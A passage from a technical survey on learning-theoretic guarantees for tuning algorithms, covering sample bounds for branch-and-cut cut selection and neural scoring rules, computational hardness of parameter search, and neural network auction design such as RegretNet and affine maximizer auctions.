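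The error also scales with the cap, even for path-wise scores. With a pseudo-dimension of 180, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the cap U, the explicit bound from the auction sections requires about 310,000 solved programs. If the cap is 10,000 nodes, that error is 1,000 nodes, which is too large to be useful when a typical tree has 200. But real step functions have far fewer steps than the worst case, so bounds based on the sample are much smaller, as in the CPLEX experiment in the previous section.

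### Cuts at the root

Solvers often add most of their cuts at the root, because those cuts remain valid throughout the tree. *Sample Complexity of Tree Search Configuration* (Balcan, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) gave the first sample bounds for learning such cuts. The parameters are the multipliers of a single Chvátal–Gomory cut, one for each of the m constraints, and performance is again tree size.

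Tree size is just as sensitive to these multipliers. If Jeroslow's equation is written as two inequalities, one in each direction, the cut depends only on the difference between their multipliers. With 41 variables, a difference of 0.512 gives a cut that limits the sum of the variables to at most 20. The equation requires 20.5, so the solver stops at once. With a difference of 0.513, the limit is 21, which excludes nothing, and the tree has over a million nodes.

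But the cut changes only when one of its rounded numbers changes. The van problem has eight constraints, the weight limit and the seven limits of the form xᵢ ≤ 1. As the multipliers vary between 0 and 1, the coefficient of item 1 is at most 41 before rounding, so it passes at most 41 whole numbers. Adding up these limits for all seven items and for the right-hand side gives 324 hyperplanes. For programs with eight constraints and no more hyperplanes than this, shattering N of them requires

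2ᴺ ≤ (324N + 1)⁸,

which holds only up to N = 122. In general, if the absolute values of all the numbers in the constraints add up to at most s, the pseudo-dimension is O(m log(m(s + n))).

A solver can also add cuts one after another, and each new cut may combine earlier ones. For W such cuts, Balcan and colleagues treat all the multipliers together. The boundaries are then curved, because the multipliers of later cuts multiply those of earlier ones. The resulting bound is O(mW² log(mW(s + n))). If we instead count one cut at a time, as with several alignments in a row, the boundaries stay flat. The numbers in the constraints can at most double with each cut, which accounts for one of the two factors of W.

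Fixed multipliers make sense only when every program has the same constraints in the same order, as when a company solves the same routing problem each day with new demands. Otherwise it is more natural to learn how to choose among candidate cuts. SCIP scores a cut by

0.6 · efficacy + 0.1 · parallelism + 0.5 · directed cutoff distance + 0.1 · integral support.

Efficacy is the distance from the fractional solution to the cut, and parallelism measures how closely the cut lines up with the objective. The directed cutoff distance is the distance from the fractional solution to the cut, measured towards the best whole-number solution found so far. Integral support is the share of the cut's variables that must be whole numbers.

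If the solver picks one of r candidate cuts using d weights, only the hyperplanes where two cuts tie matter. The general theorem of Balcan and colleagues then gives a bound of O(d log(rd)). With 500 candidates and four weights, the bound is 98. Tree size affects this bound only through U, because the weights control a single decision, which determines the rest of the tree.

### Neural networks as scoring rules

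Researchers have begun to replace weighted sums with neural networks, which can use many more features of a node or cut. Cheng and Basu extended the bounds to these networks in 2025. They assume that

- each score is a piecewise polynomial function of the parameters;
- the number of options at each decision has a fixed limit;
- the solver stops after at most M rounds, each consisting of a choice of node, cuts and branching variable;
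- the solver breaks ties by a fixed rule.

Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, meet the first condition. For a network with d weights in L layers, the pseudo-dimension is

O( L·d·( M·log ρ + log(number of units) ) ),

where ρ is the largest number of combinations of options in one round. After M rounds there are at most ρᴹ situations in which the solver can find itself. Comparing the scores in all of them takes a number of polynomials that is exponential in M, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. For weighted sums of features, the bound is O(dM log ρ), which removes a term d log d from the 2021 result for tree search.

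The factor M makes the bound large when a network acts at every node. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights in three layers. If it only chooses cuts at the root, picking ten of 500 candidates in each of five rounds, the expression inside O(·) is about 14 million, using logarithms to base 2. If three such networks make all three decisions for 1,000 rounds, on programs with 500 variables and 500 constraints, the expression is about 1.8 billion.

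Cheng and Basu also give a bound that depends on the sampled programs. It replaces ρᴹ with the number of situations that can arise on them, which can be far smaller because many searches end early. If the branching network sees only the current subproblem, a term proportional to n can replace M log ρ, because there are at most 3ⁿ subproblems.

### Accurate scores and large trees

These guarantees concern the average size of the tree. Measuring it requires running the solver to the end on every program for every network, so developers often train on a signal that takes less computation. For branching, they usually train the network to predict the scores from *strong branching*, which calculates the falls in the bound exactly but is too slow to use at every node. Cheng and Basu (2026) prove in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* that accurate predictions do not guarantee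 small trees, even with unlimited data. The table applies their theorems to particular sizes.

| Change | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|
| Every branching score moves by an arbitrarily small amount (their family of programs, n = 20) | at most 41 | at least 2,097,151 |
| The solver departs from strong branching at 10 nodes (n = 70) | 141 | at least 20,480 |
| The limit in each of 20 cuts rises from 1 to 1.01 | 1 | 2,097,151 |
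| The solver picks 90 cuts by how far each lowers the bound, instead of by efficacy | at most 181 | at least 6,139 |

The example with 20 cuts uses 20 separate triangles and asks for as many corners as possible, with no two joined by an edge. The best solution takes one corner per triangle, 20 in all, but the relaxation takes half of each corner, for a total of 30. A cut that limits each triangle to 1 lowers the bound to 20 and ends the search. A limit of 1.01 gives a bound of 20.2, which closes 98 per cent of the gap. Whichever corner the solver then branches on, both subproblems still contain a best solution, so their bounds never fall below 20 and the solver must continue until it has dealt with all 20 triangles. A solver could avoid this problem by rounding 20.2 down to 20, since the number of corners is whole.

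Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases, which don't contradict the good results of learned policies on particular kinds of problem. But they mean that a low prediction error on strong branching scores can't replace measuring tree sizes. The sample bounds hold for any network in the family, however it was trained, but using them requires the tree sizes it produces on the sample.

### Lower bounds for learning to cut

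Khalife and Lodi prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to train a network that reads an integer program and outputs the multipliers of one Chvátal–Gomory cut. They measure a cut's quality either by the size of the resulting tree or by the share of the gap between the relaxation and the true optimum that the cut closes. Under both measures, learning to choose cuts takes at least as many samples, up to constant factors, as the standard problem of fitting the same family of networks to arbitrary labels. The resulting lower bound is of order k/ε, where k is the VC dimension of the networks' outputs when all but n of the inputs are fixed.

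The proof encodes a classification problem in integer programs. Each program contains a redundant constraint whose coefficients are a data point for the network to classify. It also contains a constraint such as 2x₂ ≤ 3. A multiplier of ½ on this constraint gives the cut x₂ ≤ 1, which removes the fractional part of the solution, but a multiplier just below ½ gives 0 ≤ 1, which has no effect. The network's label for the data point determines which multiplier it outputs. So if the networks can shatter a set of points, they can close the gap or leave it open in any pattern across the corresponding programs.

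For ReLU networks with d weights in L layers, the lower bound is of order (1/ε)·d′L·log(d′/L), where d′ is the number of weights excluding the first-layer weights applied to the fixed inputs. The known upper bound is of order dL/ε², up to logarithmic factors. When d′ is close to d, the bounds differ by a factor of about 1/ε, or 20 for ε = 0.05. Khalife and Lodi suspect that this gap remains without further assumptions about the distribution.

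As with the λ-auctions, however, the programs do not conflict, because a network that always outputs a multiplier of ½ closes the gap on all of them. The construction therefore applies to uniform convergence, but not to every learning method.

### Measured tree sizes

Khalife and Lodi also trained networks to choose one cut from those that the solver's linear programming method generates at the root. They used 1,000 set covering problems with 50 sets and 30 elements each, and 1,000 facility location problems with ten facilities and ten customers each. Set covering means finding the cheapest collection of sets that covers every element, and facility location means deciding where to build facilities to serve customers at the lowest cost. They switched off the solver's own cuts and heuristics. The table gives the average number of nodes on 250 test problems of each kind.

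| Method for choosing the cut | Set covering | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 4.95 | 86.31 |
| Network trained on tree size | 8.27 | 128.85 |
| Network trained on gap closed | 8.65 | 134.61 |
| Parallelism with the objective | 8.29 | 144.09 |
| Random choice | 9.71 | 152.46 |

On facility location, the network trained on tree size built trees 11 per cent smaller than the parallelism rule did, about a quarter of the possible improvement. On set covering it did no better than the rule. Training on the gap closed gave slightly worse results on both, but it takes much less computation because it requires one linear program per cut instead of a complete search. The problems are tiny by industrial standards, and the test problems came from the same generators as the training problems.

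A tuned setting can do badly on problems from a different source, even when they look similar. Balcan and colleagues varied the weight μ in CPLEX's linear scoring rule, with cuts and heuristics switched off, and ran the solver once for each different tree that varying μ can produce. They used 100 problems from each of two generators of combinatorial auctions and 500 problems each from facility location, clustering and fitting a linear classifier. The best μ was close to 1 for facility location, clustering and the auctions in which bids follow geographical regions. On the auctions from the other generator, called "arbitrary", that value gave trees three times as large as the best μ did. Both sets of auctions are the same kind of integer program, so an auctioneer who tunes a solver on one market should tune it again for the next.

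### Linear programs on graphics processors

Branch-and-cut solves a linear program at every node, and the linear programming solver has parameters too. PDLP is a recent method that takes many steps, each needing little computation. Most of that computation is multiplying a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do very quickly. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (Prasad and Sharma, 2026) bounds the number of samples needed to tune PDLP, measuring performance by the number of steps.

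They start with the simpler method PDLP builds on. It has two parameters, a step size and a weight that balances progress on the linear program against progress on its dual. Each step moves the current solution along a gradient, then moves any variable outside its limits back to the nearest limit. Once denominators are cleared, the sign of a polynomial in the two parameters determines whether a variable has to be moved back. After T steps, the number of boundary curves is exponential in T, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and their degree is at most 2T. The sample bound therefore grows roughly linearly with the cap on the number of steps.

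PDLP adds restarts, averaging and rescaling of the data. Prasad and Sharma study two of its parameters, one that smooths changes in the weight between restarts and one that controls the rescaling. Open-source versions fix them at 0.5 and 1. Both appear in exponents, so the boundaries are Pfaffian functions instead of polynomials, but the sample bound is still polynomial. In small experiments, tuning the two parameters strongly affected how fast the solver converged, and the best values varied greatly between kinds of linear program.

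## Searching for the best parameters and testing the result

A sample bound limits how far the average performance of a set of parameters on past instances can be from its expected performance on new ones, but it gives no way of finding the parameters with the best average. Finding them is a separate computational problem, which can be hard even when a small sample is enough for an accurate estimate.

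### Exact search, region by region

With one parameter, exact search is usually easy. On each profile, the revenue of a mixed bundling auction (MBA) can bend or jump at no more than n + 1 values of the boost. The seller finds these values by solving the n + 1 optimisation problems once per profile, then sorts them for the whole sample. Average revenue is linear between neighbouring values, so its maximum lies at one end. With five bidders and 10,000 profiles, she has at most 60,000 values to check. If the best one falls on a jump and the tie is broken the wrong way, she can move the boost slightly to the better side and lose almost no revenue.

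With more parameters, she has to check regions. For a single two-part tariff with four units and 1,000 recorded buyers, each buyer contributes ten lines, and the resulting 10,000 lines can cut the plane into about 50 million regions. Total revenue is linear within each region, so its maximum lies at a corner, which a small linear program can find. A computer can solve 50 million of these programs. But an MBA with reserve prices for two items and two bidders has three parameters and up to 48 planes per profile, so 1,000 profiles can produce about 18 trillion regions. In general, N instances with t hyperplanes each make up to about (Nt)ᵈ regions when there are d parameters, so checking them all is feasible only for one or two parameters.

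Many of these regions don't occur on real data. *Output-sensitive ERM-based techniques for data-driven algorithm design* (Balcan, Seiler and Sharma, 2022) describes a search whose running time depends on the regions it finds. It starts at any tariff and works out what the buyer takes there. If she takes two of the four units, only four of the ten lines matter, those on which she is indifferent between two units and some other option. A linear program then checks whether each line forms part of the region's boundary. In the earlier example with values of 6, 9, 11 and 12, the region where the buyer takes two units has three edges: u = 2, u = 3 and f + 2u = 9. The line for two units against four, u = 1.5, lies outside the region, so the search drops it. The search then steps across each edge into the next region and repeats until it finds no new ones. After doing this for each buyer, the seller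 runs the same search on the whole sample, using only the edges kept for each buyer.

For a single tariff with κ units and a sample of N buyers, a refined version takes time of order R + Nκ log(Nκ), where R is the number of regions for the whole sample. Balcan and colleagues prove that R is at most of order N²κ. An earlier algorithm took time of order N³κ³. For 1,000 buyers and four units, N²κ is 4 million and N³κ³ is 64 billion.

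The same idea works for procedures that make many decisions in a row. For clustering procedures that repeatedly merge two clusters, the search splits a region only where the next merge changes. On a problem with n points and two parameters, it takes time of order R·n³, where R now counts the regions for that problem, while the earlier method takes time of order n¹⁸ log n. The running time still grows steeply with the number of parameters, and R can be very large.

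### Stopping short of the best

Most searches therefore stop at parameters that are good but not the best. The first section showed that if a search ends with a sample average ρ below the best, the seller loses at most 2ε + ρ. In 2016, Balcan and colleagues proved a sharper bound that also covers searches that come within a given percentage of the best.

Let Ã be the auction the search finds, Â the empirical optimum and B the best auction in the family. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, no auction's sample average exceeds its expected revenue by more than ε, and let

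η = U·√( ln(4/δ) / (2N) ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

- if S(Ã) ≥ S(Â) − ρ, then E(Ã) ≥ E(B) − ε − η − ρ;
- if S(Ã) ≥ (1 − α)·S(Â), then E(Ã) ≥ (1 − α)·E(B) − ε − (1 − α)·η.

The second line follows from the chain

E(Ã) ≥ S(Ã) − ε ≥ (1 − α)·S(Â) − ε ≥ (1 − α)·S(B) − ε,

together with Hoeffding's inequality, which keeps S(B) above E(B) − η. The paper states this form for losses, with 1 + α in place of 1 − α, and suggests treating revenue as a negative loss. With negative numbers, though, its condition would require the search to beat the empirical optimum, so the form above restates it for revenue.

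Suppose a seller tunes an MBA for two bidders on 100,000 profiles. No allocation is worth more than $100 in total, so U is $100. She tries every whole-dollar boost from $0 to $100. With two bidders, revenue rises by at most $2 for each extra dollar of boost. Rounding the best boost down to a whole dollar, which is safe for MBAs as explained earlier, therefore costs her at most $2 per sale. If the best boost on her grid earns an average of $38 per sale, the empirical optimum earns an average of at most $40, so her boost earns at least 95 per cent of that optimum.

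With δ = 0.05 and a pseudo-dimension of 2, ε is $2.60 and η is $0.47. The theorem gives

E(Ã) ≥ 0.95·E(B) − $3.05.

If the best MBA earns $40 on average, hers earns at least $34.95, which is $40 less 5 per cent and a further $3.05. A million profiles would shrink the $3.05 to about $1.03, but reducing the 5 per cent requires a finer grid. Steps of ten cents require 1,001 boosts and cost at most 20 cents per sale.

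The 95 per cent figure comes from the rounding argument, which limits how much the search could have missed. Hill climbing gives no such limit, so a seller who uses it knows only that E(Ã) is at least S(Ã) − ε, or $35.40 here, and not how much better another boost might be.

### When search is provably hard

In *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms* (November 2026), Sharma proved that finding the empirical optimum is NP-hard for several standard procedures. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

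One result concerns the Chvátal–Gomory cuts from the previous section. An engineer wants a single vector of multipliers that generates one cut in each training program, with each cut solving its program at the root. Each program is easy to solve on its own. For example, one program maximises the integer x subject to three copies of 2x ≤ 1. Its relaxation gives x = ½. If the three multipliers add up to σ, the cut is ⌊2σ⌋x ≤ ⌊σ⌋, which forces x to 0 exactly when σ is at least ½ and below 1.

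Other programs in the sample force each multiplier to lie either between 1/8 and 1/7, which stands for "false", or between just above 1/4 and 2/7, which stands for "true". Three false multipliers add up to at most 3/7, which is too little for the cut to finish this program. If at least one is true, the sum is between ½ and 6/7, and the cut finishes it. The program therefore represents a logical clause that is satisfied when at least one of its three variables is true. Finding multipliers that finish every program means satisfying every clause of a formula, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

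Sharma shows that even getting within a certain constant of the best average tree size is NP-hard, so ρ can't always be made small in polynomial time. The engineer still needs few samples, because the pseudo-dimension on these programs is at most of order d log d for d multipliers. The hardness result requires d to grow. If d is fixed and the coefficients are bounded, enumerating regions takes polynomial time.

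A single parameter can also be hard to tune. The Lasso fits a regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty varies, the pattern of positive, negative and zero coefficients changes, and with p variables these changes can divide the range of penalties into (3ᵖ + 1)/2 segments, or 1.7 billion for 20 variables. Sharma proves that deciding whether any penalty in a given range achieves zero validation error is NP-complete. But the proof relies on input numbers of vastly different sizes, and Gaussian noise in the data makes the expected number of segments polynomial.

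| What the engineer tunes | What is NP-hard | Assumption behind "no fast algorithm" | After small random changes to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers of one cut | finishing every program at the root | P ≠ NP | still hard for changes of up to 2.5 per cent, if randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time |
| Lasso penalty | reaching zero validation error | P ≠ NP | polynomially many segments on average |
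| Exponent in a clustering rule | producing a given split into two clusters | P ≠ NP | polynomially many different outputs on average, if the distances are independent |
| Step size of gradient descent, on objectives that may jump | minimising the average number of steps | P ≠ NP | open |

None of these results needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The construction uses only two multipliers per logical variable, so the hypothesis would have implied that searching for cut multipliers can take time exponential in their number. Without it, only the conclusion from P ≠ NP remains.

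### Auctions computed by neural networks

For auctions with many parameters, designers mostly use gradient methods, which change the parameters step by step in whichever direction raises average revenue. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) replaced the whole auction with two neural networks, together called RegretNet. One network takes in all the bids and outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder gets it. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the value her bids place on what she expects to receive, so a truthful bidder never expects to lose by taking part, whatever the networks' weights.

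This design does not make the auction truthful, so Dütting and colleagues penalise *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying, given the other bids. If Ann values an item at $10 and Bob bids $7, her regret in a first-price auction is $3, because she gains nothing by bidding $10 and almost $3 by bidding just over $7. In a second-price auction, her regret is zero. Training maximises average revenue minus a penalty on average regret, and the penalty grows as long as regret persists. To estimate regret, the program runs a further optimisation for every bidder in every sampled profile, starting from a false report and taking 25 gradient steps that increase the bidder's gain from lying.

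With one additive bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.554 on average, against 0.550 for the best truthful auction. Its regret was below 0.001, and this small departure from truthfulness makes the extra revenue possible. With two bidders it earned 0.878, against 0.862 for the best affine maximiser auction (AMA) it was compared with. Dütting and colleagues think it highly unlikely that regret explains such gains. But Tang and Sandholm's hill climbing had already reached 0.872 with an exactly truthful AMA, and RegretNet's remaining lead of 0.006 is close to the 0.004 that regret produced with one bidder.

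Since regret is estimated on a sample, it has to generalise along with revenue. Dütting and colleagues bound both. If no bidder values any bundle at more than 1, then with high probability every auction the networks can represent satisfies

E(A) ≥ S(A) − 2nΔ − C·n·√( ln(1/δ)/N ),

average regret ≤ average regret on the sample + 2Δ + C′·√( ln(1/δ)/N ),

where C and C′ are constants and the regret is averaged over bidders. For networks with L hidden layers of K units, d weights in total, and absolute weights that add up to at most W,

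Δ = O( √( L·d·ln( N·W·max(K, nm) ) / N ) ).

The proof covers the family with a finite set of auctions, so that every auction in the family is within some small γ of one in the set on every possible bid profile. A bidder's gain from any lie, and therefore her largest gain, then differs by at most 2γ between the two auctions. They must be close on every profile because the best lie may produce a profile that is not in the sample.

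The bound is uninformative for the networks in these experiments. For two bidders and two items, the networks have two hidden layers of 100 units and about 22,000 weights, and Dütting and colleagues trained them on 640,000 profiles. Even with W = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, Δ is about 1.1, while values don't exceed 1. The theorem also concerns the largest possible gain from lying, whereas training and testing use the largest gain that a gradient search finds, which may be smaller. For testing, Dütting and colleagues searched harder, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points for each of 10,000 new profiles.

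*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) bounds how much a bidder can gain by lying, and the bounds hold for a whole family of mechanisms at once. In one version, the bidder must choose her report before she knows her own value or anyone else's. A small gain in this version is a weaker requirement than low regret, because she cannot tailor her lie to those values.

Like RegretNet, recent networks often produce auctions that are only approximately truthful. This is true of *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026), which uses graph-attention networks for bidders who value bundles. Designers usually judge such auctions by their revenue and regret alone. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) instead changes features inside a trained network and observes how allocations, payments and incentives respond.

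### Networks that are truthful by construction

A designer can avoid regret altogether by training an AMA instead. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) trains a list of allocations, which may be lotteries, along with a boost for each allocation and a weight for each bidder. During training, a softmax replaces the choice of the best allocation, but the finished auction chooses the best allocation exactly and is exactly truthful. The seller has to measure its revenue again after training because the smoothed auction may have earned a different amount.

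These auctions also generalise better in theory, because the bound depends only on the final list and not on the size of the network that produced it. For two bidders, two items and 32 lotteries, the auction consists of 162 numbers: 128 probabilities, 32 boosts and two weights. Its revenue is piecewise a ratio of polynomials in these numbers, so the polynomial method from the section on general procedures applies and limits the pseudo-dimension to about 4,200. The experiments in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* use up to 32,000 training steps with 2,048 profiles each, or about 65 million profiles in all. If the profiles are all fresh, the average revenue on the sample exceeds the expected revenue by at most about 4 per cent of U for every auction of this size. Few sellers have 65 million records, so most could reach this number only if they knew the distribution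 well enough to generate profiles.

The restriction to AMAs can reduce revenue when bidders' values are correlated. Suppose Ann's value for an item is uniform between 0 and 1, and Bob's is always 1 minus Ann's. The best auction charges Ann 1 minus Bob's bid when she wins, which is her full value, so her price falls as Bob's bid rises. In an AMA, a winner's price never falls when a rival bids more. The paper on correlation-aware payments therefore adds a charge to each bidder that depends only on the other bids. Bidders can't influence their own charges, so the auction stays truthful, but they may end up paying more than their values. Training penalises such losses, and a bound of order √(ln(1/δ)/N) covers the average loss on new profiles. A bidder who would still lose money can opt out after the result, and the auction remains truthful.

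With two bidders, two items and strong negative correlation, this auction earned 0.826 after opt-outs, compared with 0.748 for the learned AMA and 0.270 for VCG. With five bidders, five items and weaker correlation, it beat the AMA by less than 1 per cent.

GemNet (2024), a neural network, is exactly truthful and can in principle represent the best auction, but its training may not find it. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) adds certificates, which are upper limits on the revenue of any truthful auction when values take finitely many levels. A designer can compare an auction's revenue with this limit to see how much, at most, a better search or a richer family of auctions could add.

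### Testing the chosen auction

A seller who can't analyse her search can still test its result. She sets some records aside beforehand, chooses one auction using the rest, and then computes its average revenue on the records she set aside. Since the auction does not depend on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and

N ≥ (U²/2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

test profiles put the average within ε of the expected revenue. For an error of a tenth of U and δ = 0.05, she needs 185 profiles, whether the auction has one boost or a million weights. An error of 1 per cent of U takes 18,445. A uniform bound with an error of a tenth of U takes more than 5,000 profiles for a single boost and about a million for 20 boosts.

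Because the uniform bound covers every auction in the family, the seller can use all her records for the search. The bound also limits how far her chosen auction falls short of the best one in the family, provided the search is exact or nearly so. A test measures only what one auction earns, so it cannot reveal a better auction that the search missed.

The test's guarantee no longer holds once she uses the result to change the auction. If she fixes 20 candidates in advance and tests them all, a union bound raises the number of profiles she needs from 185 to 335. If she revises the auction after each test, the next candidate depends on the test records. If she looks only at whether each candidate passes, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ auctions she could have tried after 100 rounds, so 3,650 profiles are enough. This count no longer applies if she looks at the exact averages or at individual records.

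The first sign of overfitting is a gap between the average revenue on the training records and the average on the test records. Suppose her auction averages $62 on the training records and $48 on 10,000 test records, with U = $100. Chance can move the test average at most about $1.36 away from the expected revenue, so the $62 was too high. Other signs are parameters that change a lot when she trains on a different half of the records, and boosts or lotteries that affect only a handful of past sales.

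A larger test set leaves two problems with measuring regret. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average gain from lying that the search finds, but the search may miss larger gains. The average can also hide large incentives for individual bidders, since an average regret of 0.001 is compatible with one bidder in 500 gaining 0.5 by lying. For RegretNet-style auctions, *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* cites a 2020 method that computes regret exactly, which solves the first problem but not the second.

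### Bidders who change or respond

Test records and training records usually come from the same period, so a test won't reveal that bidders have changed since. If a fraction τ of new profiles comes from a different source, expected revenue can shift by up to τU. With U = $100 and τ = 0.1, the shift can be as large as $10, ten times a sampling error of $1. A random split of the records hides such a change because both parts contain the same mix. Training on older records and testing on the latest ones can reveal it if it has already begun.

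The auction itself may also change how bidders behave. A truthful auction removes the reason to lie in a single sale, but bidders may still gain by lying if today's bids set tomorrow's terms. Suppose Ann is the only bidder in two successive sales and values the item at $10 in both. Today's price is $4, and the seller will set tomorrow's price equal to today's bid. If Ann bids $10, she gains $6 today and nothing tomorrow. If she bids $5, she gains $6 today and $5 tomorrow. The seller can remove this incentive by excluding each bidder's own records from the data used to set her terms. But bidders can still collude, and according to the paper on correlation-aware payments, charges based on rivals' bids may encourage them to collude or to bid below their values.

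Small regret in an approximately truthful auction doesn't guarantee that the seller loses little when bidders respond, because it limits only what a bidder can gain by lying. Suppose an auction sells an item for $10 to a bidder who reports a value of $10, but charges a bidder who reports $9.95 only 9.9 cents for a 1 per cent chance of getting it. A bidder whose value is $10 gains a tenth of a cent by reporting $9.95, and the seller's revenue drops from $10 to 9.9 cents. A test on old records would show revenue of $10 and regret of $0.001. To see how bidders respond, the seller can run the new auction in a random share of sales and compare its revenue with that of the old auction over the same weeks.
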